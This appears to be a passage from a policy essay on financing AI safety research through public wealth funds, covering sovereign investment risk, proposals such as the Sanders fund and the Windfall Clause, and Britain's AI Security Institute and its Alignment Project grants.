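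Buying shares moved the risk to the investor. When Citibank's borrowers defaulted in the 1980s, its depositors lost nothing. In November 2007 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup, the bank's parent company, and agreed to convert the investment into shares at a price of at least $31.83 each. By early 2010 the shares cost less than $5. Abu Dhabi bore the loss itself, and no borrowing country had to cut its imports to repay the money.

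Saudi Arabia has since taken more risk. It ran deficits in 2024 and 2025, and has been buying foreign shares with borrowed money, which it will still owe if the shares fall. A public AI fund that borrowed to expand would owe the kind of fixed payments that caused so much trouble in 1982.

### Would a public fund pay for safety?

Most of the current proposals would spend the money on something else.

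| Proposal | Main uses | Is safety research among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Token and revenue tax (Casar, Jacobs and Foushee) | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care | No |
| Data-centre tax changes (Senator Ron Wyden) | Partly help for displaced workers | Not mentioned by Osmonbekov |
| Tax based partly on energy use (Senator Elizabeth Warren) | Investment in workers | Not mentioned by Osmonbekov |
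| Sanders's wealth fund | Direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Payments to citizens | No |
| Windfall Clause | The common good, especially reducing harm from AI | It could be |

Politicians have good reasons for these choices. Workers who have lost their jobs need help, and people notice a cheque more easily than an accident that was prevented. Paying the estimated $1,000 per person from the Sanders fund would use up the full $350 billion, leaving nothing for health care or housing, let alone safety.

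But safety research would need very little of that money. Coefficient is expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety and related work this year, and spending the same amount from the fund would cost each American roughly $3 of their $1,000. The field would struggle to use even 1 per cent of the fund's payout, or $3.5 billion a year, because so few people can supervise research. Safety is therefore more likely to lose out because few voters would fight for it than because the fund couldn't afford it.

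A law could reserve a fixed yearly sum, adjusted for inflation, for safety research. A fixed percentage would be worse, since it would give researchers too much money in a boom and then cut them off in a crash. Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain pays for safety research from ordinary taxes. Its government promised £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year. It tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them.

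In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached about £27 million, and the project had announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Because the institute runs the programme, a researcher whose work might embarrass OpenAI can apply for a grant without asking the company for money.

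The sums are small compared with private giving. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI and related work in August 2026 alone, about four times the institute's yearly budget. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, now leads Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI grant. His move fits Berger's remark that government institutes struggle to keep their staff, though an expert who moves to a nonprofit can still contribute to the field.

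The evidence on speed is mixed. Britain assembled its taskforce within months, but the Alignment Project announced its first grants almost seven months after its launch. Coefficient, by contrast, approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in twelve days. A slower process can be worthwhile if outside experts use the time to catch weak proposals, but it is a poor way to respond to something like the Hugging Face break-in.

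Governments also change their minds about what safety means. When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the American institute's name in June 2025. Technical work continued in both countries, but an institute that depends on a yearly budget has little protection against a minister who wants to change its priorities.

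### Democratic control and political control

The best argument for a public fund is that voters can remove a government that spends badly, but have no such power over Moskovitz or over Anthropic, which owns its Public Benefit Fund. This matters because the public would bear the loss if an AI system did serious harm. But voters judge a government on many things at once, and few will choose a candidate because of safety grants.

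The Sanders bill is meant to limit politicians' influence over the fund. Seven commissioners, no more than four from the same party, would manage it for five-year terms, and the president could remove one only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they would have to publish their votes.

Under the bill, the president would choose the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the majority leader of the Senate, for four seats, and the speaker of the House, for three. If one party held the Senate and the presidency, it could appoint four of its own members, a majority, and win every vote. One seat is for someone who represents public safety or national security, but the bill doesn't require that person to know anything about AI.

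The commission would hold half of every class of each company's shares, enough to block most shareholder decisions but not to win a vote alone. The directors it chose could put public safety ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders. If the commission was worried that a model was dangerous, it could therefore press the company to delay it, a power that neither a tax nor a donor would provide.

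It would also lose money by doing so. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 10 per cent, the $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100. With a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, the same fall would reduce a 5 per cent payout by only $375 million, or about a dollar per person. A government could easily ignore the smaller loss, but the larger one would give millions of voters a financial reason to oppose regulation.

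Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the state would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere, much as American regulators protected the big banks in the 1980s by letting them delay recognising their losses. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* also warns that a government shareholder would protect dominant companies from new competitors.

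Some companies may want this protection. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI could be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower risk of regulation and heavy taxes among the reasons for a company to sign the Windfall Clause. This may be a fair trade for the public if it gives up a clumsy tax, but a bad one if it gives up inspections.

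Governments already own stakes in technology companies. The United States has announced about 30 deals with private companies and holds 10 per cent of Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It bought the Intel stake with money left over from an earlier programme, so Congress did not have to vote on new funds. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, more than seven times its safety institute's 2025 budget. Norway has a similar conflict of interest over oil, because it taxes the industry heavily, owns most of Equinor and sets climate policy.

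A government could reduce the conflict by selling its AI shares gradually and putting the proceeds into a broad mix of investments. It would give up its shareholder votes, but it could still regulate the companies, and strict regulation would no longer cut the fund's income. An independent board could choose the grants, perhaps with its votes split between groups as they were in the agricultural fund of the 1970s.

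Paying $1 billion a year for safety research indefinitely would take an endowment of about $33 billion at Norway's rate of 3 per cent. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, sold at the listing price, would raise more than twice that. If the shares fell by 60 per cent before the government sold them, the stake would raise $30 billion, slightly less than the endowment requires.
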